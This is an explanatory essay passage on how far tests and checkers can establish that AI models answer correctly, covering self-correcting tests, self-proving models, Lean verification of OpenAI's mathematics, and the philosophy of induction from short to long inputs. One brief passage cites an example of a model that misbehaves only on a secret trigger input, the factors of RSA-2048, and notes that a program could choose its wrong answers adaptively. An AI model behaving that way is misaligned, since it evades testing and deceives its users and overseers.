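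f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for all strings x and y, where + adds bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Every such function looks at a fixed set of positions and returns 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1, and 0 otherwise.

The test draws two random strings x and y, runs the program f on x, y and x + y, and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). The tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs. If f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each test fails with probability at least ε.

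To prove this, write output 0 as +1 and output 1 as −1. A test then passes exactly when the three outputs multiply to +1, so their product averages 1 − 2q, where q is the chance of failure. For each linear function, let c be the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the fraction on which f disagrees. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of the c's add up to 1 and their cubes add up to the average product. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c times the sum of the squares, so it is at most the largest c, which is 1 − 2ε. So 1 − 2q ≤ 1 − 2ε, which gives q ≥ ε.

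By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that f agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs.

That leaves up to 2 × 10^88 wrong answers, and f(x), the answer to the user's input x, could be one of them. Instead of relying on f(x), the user draws a random string r and computes f(x + r) − f(r). If both outputs match the linear function, the difference is its value at x. Each of r and x + r, taken alone, is a uniformly random string, so each output is wrong with probability at most 1%, and the difference is wrong with probability at most 2%. A majority vote over 15 choices of r reduces the probability of error to less than one in a billion.

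This self-correction works even for an input that no tester could construct. Suppose the program is wrong on a single secret string, much as the model in Christiano's example misbehaves only on the factors of RSA-2048. If a user submits that string, the procedure runs the program on random strings instead, and each has a 1 in 2^300 chance of being the secret one.

The tester still has to check that the linear function is the intended one. Its values on the 300 strings that contain a single 1 determine all its other values, so the tester computes those 300 values by self-correction and compares them with the specification. Running f directly on these strings would not be enough, because all 300 could be among the inputs f gets wrong. With 15 votes for each value, the procedure takes about 10,000 runs, including the linearity tests.

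A similar method works for Dijkstra's multiplier. To multiply x by y, the owner draws random 27-bit numbers r and s and uses the identity

xy = (x − r)(y − s) + (x − r)s + r(y − s) + rs

The subtractions wrap around at 2^27 so that every result is still a 27-bit number, and a few shifts and additions correct for the wrapping afterwards. Each of the four pairs the circuit multiplies is then uniformly random. If 300 random products have all been right, the owner can be 95% confident that the circuit is right on at least 99% of pairs. Then the sum of the four products is wrong at most 4% of the time, and a majority vote over 15 attempts, which takes 60 multiplications, is wrong less than once in ten million. The owner still doesn't know that the circuit is right for every pair, but can use the vote to get the right product of any pair.

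Both methods assume that the program is a fixed function. A program that remembered earlier inputs could work out x from r and x + r, and choose its wrong answers accordingly.

These methods also depend on a known algebraic relation between the right answer on one input and the right answers on random other inputs. Most questions people ask language models have no such relation. Nobody knows how to turn a question about a particular contract into two random questions whose answers settle it. A user can reword the question several times and take the most common answer, but the rewordings all resemble the original, and a model that misreads one is likely to misread the rest.

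### Models trained to prove their answers

When no such algebra is available, the model can supply evidence with its answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then proves to a fixed checking program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. This exchange, called an interactive proof, may involve several rounds of questions from the verifier.

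A verifier can check some claims by questioning the model, even when nobody knows a short written proof of them. Suppose a model claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the model which network it came from. A capable enough model can always answer correctly if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the shuffled network contains no clue about which one was picked, so the model can only guess, and its chance of being right in all of 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

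The definition combines two guarantees of different strength. The first, soundness, is that for every input, the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the model does and however much computing power it has. A person has to prove this about the verifier. The second, which Amit and colleagues call verifiability, is about the model, which is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on inputs from a stated source. Such a model must be right with probability at least β − s on that source, because the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s.

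Only verifiability depends on where the inputs come from. On an input much longer than any in training, the model may fail every time, but the verifier will still reject each wrong answer with probability at least 1 − s.

In their experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. A standard proof of this kind uses two extra whole numbers. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof is that 18 divides both numbers and that

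4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. A checker needs only a few multiplications and divisions, and no wrong answer can pass (s = 0).

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates transcripts of conversations that ended with the verifier accepting the answer. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model produces its own attempts, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. According to *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, PaperNotes' summary of the paper, the model reached 96% verifiability when the transcripts also contained intermediate steps. On the other 4% of questions, a user would get no accepted answer. Amit and colleagues also proved that Transcript Learning converges under assumptions, including convexity,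 that training real transformers does not satisfy.

Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of the second method. But users get the soundness guarantee only if the verifier also runs on the answer they receive, not just during training.

Later work relaxes the requirement that a person write the verifier and prove it sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, which could extend the method to tasks where nobody can write one. But the verifier is then another neural network, so its soundness on untested inputs is as hard to establish as the original model's accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human checker, who may make mistakes. Repeating the check helps less here than it does in Freivalds' algorithm, because a person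 who overlooks an error once may well overlook it again.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

People now check AI answers by machine on a larger scale in mathematics than in any other field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

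About 42% of the main results had such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that results without one might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts, one because of a sign error and the other two because they depended on the first. It also revised 14 more. Infobae says outside experts found the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found it.

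A Lean proof can be far too long for anyone to read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and reported "full confidence" in the proof.

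The kernel establishes that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, provided that the code doesn't use Lean's features for adding axioms or leaving gaps in a proof. Someone still has to read the formal theorem and its definitions to see whether they express the intended result. In November the Xena project, a blog about Lean, examined 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code. It reported that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result.

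The Lean check does not establish that the written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof even though the written argument was still wrong.

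Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch does little harm to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters more to mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's lemmas.

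A formal theorem can also match its paper without answering the question people care about. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of a problem in mathematical physics with a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless it comes with further properties. Lean cannot settle this dispute because the disagreement is about which theorem to prove.

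### When checking is not enough

Checking answers saves effort only if it is easier than finding them. For some problems, whether it is easier depends on the answer. A solution to a logical formula is quick to check, but nobody knows how to give a short written proof for every formula that has no solution. Interactive proofs exist for all such formulas and for many harder problems, but in the known general methods the prover may need an impractical amount of computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore turns to doubly-efficient proofs, which also limit the prover's work.

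Even reading a very long input in full may be impractical. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier reads only a small part of the input, so it can confirm only that the claim holds for that input or for one close to it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to evaluating models. The approach suits claims about averages, such as a model's accuracy on a large set of questions, better than claims that one changed word could reverse, such as what a contract permits.

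All of these checks need an exact specification, which most requests to a language model lack. Rejecting an answer can also be a failure in itself when there is no time to try again. A flight-control program, for example, has to produce a usable command several times a second.

Checking one answer also doesn't support any conclusion about answers that nobody checks. A model may give bad medical advice, or produce false proofs when Lean is not running, even if all its published theorems are true. Even within mathematics, nobody can calculate a failure rate from published successes alone. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argued that OpenAI should also release the problems its model failed to solve. Infobae reports that there are thousands of them.

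## Arguing by analogy from short inputs to long ones

Most people who give a model long inputs have no proof about the model and no program that can check its answers. They rely on the inputs they have already tried. Suppose a law firm has checked a model's summaries of several hundred 20-page contracts and now wants to use it on a 500-page one. Its argument would run like this:

- The model handled the inputs that the firm tested.
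- The untested inputs resemble the tested ones in every respect that matters.
- The model will therefore handle the untested inputs too.

The analogy depends on short and long inputs being alike in the ways that affect whether the model answers correctly. The names of the parties to a contract presumably don't affect this, but the distance between a clause and its exception might, and that distance can be 25 times as great in the longer contract. Testing supports only the claim that the model handled the tested inputs. The claim that longer inputs are alike in the relevant ways needs separate support, since any two inputs are alike in some ways and different in others.

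### The extrapolator's circle

It is hard to see how anyone could know that two cases are alike in the relevant respects without already knowing how the untested case turns out. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. For example, researchers test chemicals on rats to learn how the chemicals would affect people. The results are useful only if rats and people respond alike, but a researcher who already knew how people respond would not need to test on rats.

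His solution is to compare mechanisms instead of outcomes. Researchers first work out, stage by stage, how the chemical produces its effect in rats. They then examine the human body only at the stages where the two species are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, and an enzyme can then make this compound harmless. This second step is much faster in mice than in rats. Toxicologists can measure it in samples of human liver, and so learn which animal is the better model for humans without exposing anyone to aflatoxin.

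A language model applies the same weights and formula to every input, but the numbers that pass through the formula change with length, so its mechanism may not be the same for long inputs as for short ones. In a longer text, attention heads average over more tokens, and the information about a token's position can take values that never occurred in training. A tester who follows Steel's advice would look at these stages first. He and Wu made this kind of comparison in their shift test, in which they gave a short string the step numbers of a long one and checked whether the answers changed. The test examines only one stage, however, and the tester still has to know every other place where length could make a difference.

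### The regularity hypothesis

Software testers have stated the claim of resemblance precisely. Bernot's point that tests prove nothing without hypotheses about the program came out of work with Marie-Claude Gaudel, whose *Testing Can Be Formal, Too* (1995) describes two such hypotheses. The uniformity hypothesis lets a test on 7 stand in for a test on 7,000. The regularity hypothesis is that if a program is correct on every input up to some size k, it is correct on every input.

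The code can support this hypothesis too. If a program adds up a list with a loop that treats each item the same way, it is hard to see how it could be right for every list of up to three items and wrong for a list of four. But this reasoning can fail even for very simple code. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported a bug that had gone unnoticed for about nine years in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. Bloch's code found the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and dividing by two. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number, and the sum can be that large only if the list has more than about a billion entries.

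The loop in Bloch's program treats every list in the same way, so a tester who relied on that resemblance would have been misled. The tester could have found the sum by asking which quantities in the calculation grow with the length of the list. Nobody can read a language model's code to look for such quantities, and nobody knows what value of k to choose.

### Whether small numbers support claims about all numbers

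Philosophers of mathematics have argued about a purer version of the same inference. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 onwards is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). Mathematicians have checked it for every even number up to about 4 × 10^18. These are all small compared with numbers in general, and philosophers disagree about whether the checks support the conjecture at all.

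In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that they do not. Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), sets out his earlier argument in five steps:

1. Every case that anyone can check is a "minute" number, meaning one that people can write in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents of exponents.
2. There are therefore infinitely many numbers that nobody can ever sample.
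3. Size is known to affect the properties of numbers.
4. Any sample is therefore biased.
5. Checking cases therefore lends no support to a claim about all numbers.

It is hard to dispute that people can check only minute numbers, since even 10^8000 counts as minute. The fact that infinitely many numbers remain unchecked matters less than it seems to because, as Baker grants, scientific laws also cover an open-ended range of cases, and scientists still accept evidence for them. Infinity matters even less for a deployed language model, whose input space is finite.

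A number's size affects its other properties. No number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, counting repeats, while 10^10 has 20. Gottlob Frege concluded in 1884 that arithmetic is poorly suited to induction, because a number's position in the series matters in a way that position in space does not.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the sample is biased. They point out that everything scientists observe is close to us in space and time, and nobody thinks this makes physics worthless. Baker replies that smallness is an objective property of a number, and that we have independent reason to think it makes a difference, whereas we have no such reason to think that being close to us changes how matter behaves. His reply applies to language models too, because the length of a prompt is an objective property and can affect the output in known ways.

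Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, has a better objection to the conclusion that the checks lend no support at all. He points out that a bias towards small numbers does not affect modest conclusions, such as that the next number anyone checks will also fit the pattern. He adds that a biased sample can still provide some evidence. Someone who has seen only European swans has some reason to think that all swans are white, although the inference would be stronger with swans from every continent. A tester of a deployed model usually wants a modest conclusion too, one that extends results over a large but finite range, such as from 100,000 tokens to a million.

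### Three reasons to distrust small cases

In *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, Paseau (2021) found that people may distrust small cases for different reasons. Suppose a tester can run at most 1,000 test prompts of up to 100,000 tokens each. A tester who thinks that larger cases always give better evidence would make every prompt 100,000 tokens long. One who thinks that small cases are peculiar would use prompts of any length above some threshold, say 10,000 tokens. One who objects that small cases alone lack variety would spread the prompts over the whole range of lengths. Paseau compares these testers to people responding to a vaccine trial in which all the participants were under ten, who might ask for the oldest volunteers available, for anyone over ten, or for a mixture of ages.

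He gives two arguments about these views. In the first, he assumes only that every extra success raises confidence in the conjecture at least slightly. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so at most 1,000 successive blocks of cases can each raise it by a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all the support that any finite number of cases could provide must therefore come from some initial stretch of the numbers. This rules out the view that larger cases always count for more. But the argument does not establish how long that stretch is, so someone who distrusts small numbers can reply that it extends far beyond anything a computer has checked.

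The second argument uses probabilities. The numbers are divided into blocks of equal length, with all the small numbers in the first block. The probability that the conjecture is true is the product, over all blocks, of the probability that a block contains no counterexample if the earlier blocks contain none. This product can be above zero only if these probabilities approach 1, so only finitely many of them can be lower than the first block's.

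In Paseau's example, someone who thinks the conjecture 70% likely would raise this to only 70.1% after checking every small number. That person must already have given the first block, which contains the small numbers, a 0.7/0.701 chance of passing, or about 99.86%. At most 248 other blocks can be less likely to pass, because with any more the product of the blocks' probabilities would fall below 70%. The first block is therefore among the 249 most likely to contain a counterexample, out of infinitely many, which is odd if small numbers are supposed to be too easy. Paseau concludes that a sceptic does best to object to the lack of variety, since that objection does not single out the small numbers.

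The argument helps someone testing a deployed model much less, because it needs infinitely many blocks. A million-token window contains only 100 blocks of 10,000 tokens. A tester who has covered the first block can, without contradiction, think each of the other 99 more likely to contain a failure. Even in mathematics, the argument works only for someone who starts with some confidence in the conjecture, since no number of successes can raise a probability of zero.

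### Baker changes his mind

By 2024 Baker had rejected the last step of his own argument. He still thinks any sample of numbers is biased, but now thinks the bias makes the evidence stronger. If 1,000 professional athletes all stay within a supposed limit on human strength, that is better evidence for the limit than if 1,000 ordinary people did, because the athletes were more likely to break it. In his view, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are also more likely than other numbers to break a general claim about numbers.

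Small numbers are unusually varied, which is one reason that checking them can be good evidence for a conjecture about all numbers. The gap between n² and (n + 1)² is 2n + 1, so above 250,000 there are runs of 1,000 consecutive numbers that contain no square. Primes also thin out, though more slowly. Rare combinations of properties tend to come early too. For example, the only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144. If a conjecture fails for numbers with some important property, a small number with that property will probably be a counterexample.

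Small numbers also include most of the boundary cases, where a property first appears and general claims often fail. Goldbach's conjecture starts at 4 because it is false for 2, and the theorem that numbers factor uniquely into primes excludes 0 and 1. But checking only the first few numbers is not enough. Every odd number up to 13 is a prime or a square, but 15 is neither.

Baker finds some support in how mathematicians work. They start with the smallest numbers and go up one at a time, and they rarely add a random sample of larger numbers even when that would be easy. He argues that if small numbers were poor evidence, mathematicians would vary their samples more. Their practice is not very strong evidence, because mathematicians who expect to settle a question by proof have little reason to design their samples carefully.

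Goldbach's conjecture offers a more specific reason to think that small numbers are the hardest test. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, uses how common primes are to estimate roughly that an even number N is the sum of two primes in about N/(2 ln² N) ways. This gives two or three ways for a number near 100, about 2,600 for a number near a million, and about 10^15 at the limit of what computers have checked. For a large number to be a counterexample, none of the many sums the estimate predicts could exist. The estimate is not a proof, but computer counts show the same upward trend.

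Baker accepts that small numbers are weak evidence for a conjecture if few of them test it. For example, only three numbers below 1,000 are perfect (equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), so checking that all three are even shows very little about perfect numbers in general. He also accepts that small numbers are weak evidence for claims that become harder to satisfy as numbers grow. The claim that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways holds for small numbers, but larger numbers have more cubes below them to combine, and 87,539,319 is a counterexample.

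### Two patterns that failed late

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). He had checked this up to 1,500. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and Russell Lehman found a specific counterexample two years later. The smallest counterexample, which Minoru Tanaka identified in 1980, is 906,150,257.

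Baker's earlier view explains why Pólya's 1,500 cases should not have convinced anyone. But it also implies that they gave no support at all, which is hard to accept when the pattern held for another 900 million cases. Anyone who predicted only that the next number would fit would have been right in all of those cases. On Baker's later view, the cases did support the conjecture, and he rightly points out that good evidence can support a false claim. But his reasons for thinking small numbers a severe test hardly apply here, because the conjecture concerns a running total over all the numbers up to n, and a single number with unusual properties has little effect on that total.

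More variety would not have helped much either. The counterexamples below a billion cluster in a stretch of about 338,000 numbers, so a random sample of 1,000 numbers below a billion would have had about a 70% chance of missing them all. Before anyone had found a counterexample, mathematicians had a better reason to doubt the conjecture than any sample gave them, because it implied exact relations in the theory of prime numbers that they thought unlikely to hold.

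The other famous case concerns the number of primes up to x, written π(x). A good approximation to it is

Li(x) = ∫ dt/ln t, with t running from 2 to x

At one million, π(x) is 78,498 and Li(x) is about 78,627. Apart from a few very small values of x, Li(x) was larger than π(x) everywhere anyone had looked, and many mathematicians thought it always would be. In the 1910s J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) eventually overtakes Li(x). Stanley Skewes worked out the first upper bounds on where this happens, which were so large that they need exponents of exponents to write down. Later work has lowered the bound to about 1.4 × 10^316.

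A bound of 10^316 is still far too large to reach by counting. Lloyd estimates that the whole universe has performed only about 10^120 operations. A search through the numbers in order could therefore have run since the Big Bang without meeting an exception near 10^316, and Littlewood knew there was one only because he had a proof. One problem for Baker's 2007 argument is that 10^316 is easy to write and so counts as minute. The example shows only that the numbers people can count up to may differ from other minute numbers, not that minute numbers differ from the rest, but this is closer to what a tester needs to know.

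This conjecture is about a running total, like Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture, another claim in number theory that turned out to be false although every known case fitted it. When a failure appears only after many small contributions add up, the early cases can all look fine.

### Whether short prompts are the harder test

Short inputs are a severe test of some things a language model has to get right. When a model adds whole numbers, for example, sums of two-digit numbers already include every pair of digits, with and without a carry from the column to the right. They also include many extreme cases, such as 57 + 48, where a carry passes through every column. This happens in about 4.5% of random two-digit sums but only about five in 10^20 random 20-digit sums, so random testing at that length would almost certainly never include it. Other extreme cases, such as empty lists,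 zeros and single-line documents, are also short. A tester who tries only long, typical inputs may miss errors that a few minutes of testing short ones would expose.

But length also brings difficulties, which resemble the exceptions that Baker allows. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will then get 99% of ten-digit sums right but only 37% of thousand-digit sums, because each extra digit is another chance to make a mistake. Goldbach's conjecture is different in this respect, since larger even numbers have more chances to satisfy it. Some tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, get easier with length, but most tasks that require the model to handle every part of an input correctly do not.

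Training makes the difference larger. According to *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), whole numbers of 15 digits or more almost never appear in print, so a model trained on ordinary text has had very little practice with them. The sample in Baker's comparison consists of people who are especially likely to break the limit, whereas testing a model on short prompts is more like testing athletes on the exercise they do every day.

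A model's success on special cases is weak evidence that it can handle long inputs, and vice versa. A tester therefore needs short inputs to test special cases and inputs of increasing length to test whether the model copes with length.

### How trained networks have done on longer inputs

Experiments on small networks show how often the argument from analogy has worked. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained transformers to add. The models did badly on five-digit numbers when the software split the numbers into arbitrary pieces. When each digit came with a marker for its place value, the models learned to accurately add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits.

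Some models could add numbers longer than those they had trained on, and others could not. As Yang and colleagues summarise the results, models trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, even with three billion weights, while models trained on 30-digit sums could add 60-digit numbers. Someone who saw only that each model did well at its training lengths could not have told which ones would also succeed on longer numbers. Beyond a certain point, more training data made little difference. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that no model had learned a rule for addition that was independent of the length of the numbers it had trained on.

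Later researchers found that a network's ability to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on depends heavily on how it represents position. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, report that models with the usual design, trained on sums of up to 10 digits, could not add longer numbers, but changing how they represented position extended this to 12 digits. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, labelled each digit with its place in its own number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. In the earlier paper on arithmetic transformers, multiplication extended from 5 digits to 35 only with priming, which adds a few long examples to the training data. Priming makes the inference safer because it no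 longer rests on short cases alone.

These results fit Steel's advice. All these networks did the same task, and a tester could have learned little from their scores at the training lengths about how they would do on longer sums. The tester could have learned far more from how each network represented position, without running any long sums.

The best-documented failure that appears only well beyond the training lengths is in a smaller network, an LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps a small memory. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) trained LSTMs on strings of n a's followed by n b's to predict each next symbol, including the end of the string. They tried 3,360 training configurations and picked the network that did best on strings somewhat longer than the training strings. The longest string in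 that network's training set had n = 21. The network was right for every n up to 72 and wrong at 73.

The 51 successes beyond the training length are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose this network partly for its performance on strings from n = 22 to n = 71. But the scoring gave very little weight to the longest strings, so the selection does not fully explain why the network succeeded on such long strings.

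The network failed because small errors in its counter added up, much as small contributions eventually changed the result in Pólya's conjecture. A network can solve the task by adding one to a counter for each a, subtracting one for each b, and predicting the end of the string when the counter reaches zero. The trained network had learned an imperfect version of this method, and its counter drifted slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that the counter loses an extra 0.0069 with each b and that the network goes wrong once the total error exceeds one half. The network then answers correctly at n = 72, where the error is 0.497, but fails at n = 73, where it is 0.504.

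In this illustration, a tester who looked at the counter at n = 20 would have seen an error of 0.14 and could have predicted roughly where the network would fail, while pass/fail results alone would have given no warning. Lan and colleagues also saw signs of the drift in the network's outputs, which gave some probability to ending the string one symbol too early. So when a model's probabilities are available, how they change with length can be better evidence than the score.

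Lan and colleagues also set the weights of a network of the same design by hand so that it counts exactly, and they say it can be shown to be correct for every n. Its average error on the training data matched the trained network's to three digits, so the training examples gave almost no reason to prefer it. The hand-built network did score about a third lower, which is better, on a measure that takes into account how much information is needed to write the network down. However, standard training methods cannot easily minimise that measure.

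In He and Wu's comparison of different network designs, how well accuracy on short inputs predicted accuracy on long ones depended on the design. They trained networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Nineteen training runs of small transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, but none maintained it at the longer lengths. One transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was no better than chance by length 50. Of 19 LSTM runs that passed the same check, 12 succeeded on the longer inputs, all on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory. The systems with built-in counters succeeded in 27 runs out of 30.

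### Large language models on long texts

The networks in those experiments were tiny and trained on only one task, so their failures do not show that today's large models will fail similarly. However, Yang and colleagues note that success on longer inputs often does not follow the scaling laws that predict how average error falls as models get larger. A larger model with a better average score on short inputs may be no better at handling longer ones.

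*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) measured this effect in 13 models that accepted at least 128,000 tokens. Each model had to answer questions about a fact hidden in a text, and the questions shared almost no words with the fact. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character had been to Dresden. GPT-4o, among the best of the models, answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, which was at most a quarter of what the models accepted, 11 of them fell below half of their short-text scores.

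Those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall in longer texts for its current models too. A law firm with good results on 20-page contracts should therefore expect somewhat worse results on 500-page ones, and its short tests cannot show how much worse.

Long arithmetic is harder to interpret because a current model can often write and run a program instead of working out the sum itself. The program will almost certainly add correctly at any length, but the model still has to copy every digit into it, so a tester would need to know how copying accuracy changes with length. Because the tool changes which similarities between short and long inputs matter, results from the model without the tool are a poor guide to how the model performs with it.

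### What a theorem adds to an analogy

An argument from analogy assumes that nothing important changes between the tested inputs and the untested ones. The theorems about sufficient test lengths replace this with an assumption exact enough to check. For a finite automaton, the assumption is a limit on the number of states. If the limit holds, the regularity hypothesis is proven for the machine, with a known value of k.

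He and Wu describe the change as one from induction to deduction. Extending results from short inputs to long ones is a guess if the learner depends on coordinates, but it follows logically from enough tests if the learner uses only coincidences. Results on short inputs therefore don't justify the stronger conclusion unless the tester also knows that the learner is of the second kind.

The theorem also identifies the fact that matters, which is how many states the automaton has. If the automaton passes all its tests and then fails on a longer string, it must have more states than the tester assumed. By contrast, the law firm would learn from a failure on the long contract only that the contracts differed in some way that mattered. But where nobody can establish a limit on the number of states, a tester who simply assumes one is still arguing by analogy.

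Mathematicians made this replacement completely for the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number from 7 onwards is the sum of three primes. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that this holds for every odd number above some limit, which left only a finite set of numbers to check. But one of the first values found for the limit was 3^(3^15), a number with nearly seven million digits, so the checks were infeasible. Over the following decades mathematicians lowered the limit, and in 2013 Harald Helfgott completed the proof, using computer checks for the smaller numbers. Theorems about transformers are now at the stage the conjecture was at when its limit was 3^(3^15), because the test lengths they currently guarantee for models of realistic size can exceed 10^156, which is also far too long to test.

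## Rival rules that agree on every test

When no theorem covers a model, no finite set of tests can rule out rival rules, which agree with the intended rule on every tested input but differ from it on at least one untested input. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke gave the standard examples.

### Grue and quus

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman invented the colour word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours for any emerald first examined in 2031.

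Goodman pointed out that "grue" needs a date in its definition only if we start with words like "green" and "blue", so the date doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. Let "bleen" apply to blue objects examined before 2030 and to green objects not examined before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. Goodman's own reason for preferring "green" was its long record of use in successful predictions, which "grue" lacks.

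David Hume asked why past regularities should continue at all. Goodman accepted that nobody can justify expecting them to, as *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains. He asked instead why people treat one statement as a reasonable conjecture and reject another that the data support equally well.

Kripke's example, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Define

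x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

The person works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person had always meant quus by "plus", so the answer should have been 5. Every sum the person has done before fits both rules. The sceptic asks what fact about the person made "plus" mean addition, and concludes that there is none. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, stress that the sceptic is not disputing arithmetic.

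Goodman's puzzle is about which of the rules that fit our evidence we should believe. Someone who could see the future would know the answer. Kripke's puzzle is about whether any fact determines which rule a person was following. His sceptic holds that even someone who knew everything about the person's past behaviour and state of mind could not find such a fact.

### Whether there is a fact about which rule a model follows

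One reply to Kripke is that people mean plus if they are disposed to answer with the sum. A language model's dispositions are unusually easy to examine. When its randomness is switched off, the weights and the surrounding program determine the output for every prompt that fits in the context window, and anyone with a copy can restart the model and ask it for 68 + 57. Barman and colleagues object that the sceptic can still ask how anyone knows that a disposition is for plus rather than quus. For a model, this is a question about evidence, and running the model settles it for any sum that someone has the resources to run.

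Kripke objected that dispositions are finite while addition is not, and this objection applies exactly to a deployed model. A sum too long for the model's window has an answer, but the model produces none. Even if the model correctly answered every sum that fits, its behaviour would match both plus and a rule that agrees with plus up to the window's limit and gives 5 beyond it. Kripke made the same point about calculating machines. Appealing to the idealised model doesn't settle which rule is being followed, because, as with counting, that can depend on whether the idealised model rounds inside attention.

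He and Wu claim to have answered Kripke, since a learner that uses only coincidences has a finite table of responses that separates plus from quus. But their guarantee also covers only what the learner's memory can hold. For most purposes this limit matters little, because nobody will act on the deployed model's answer to a sum it cannot accept as input.

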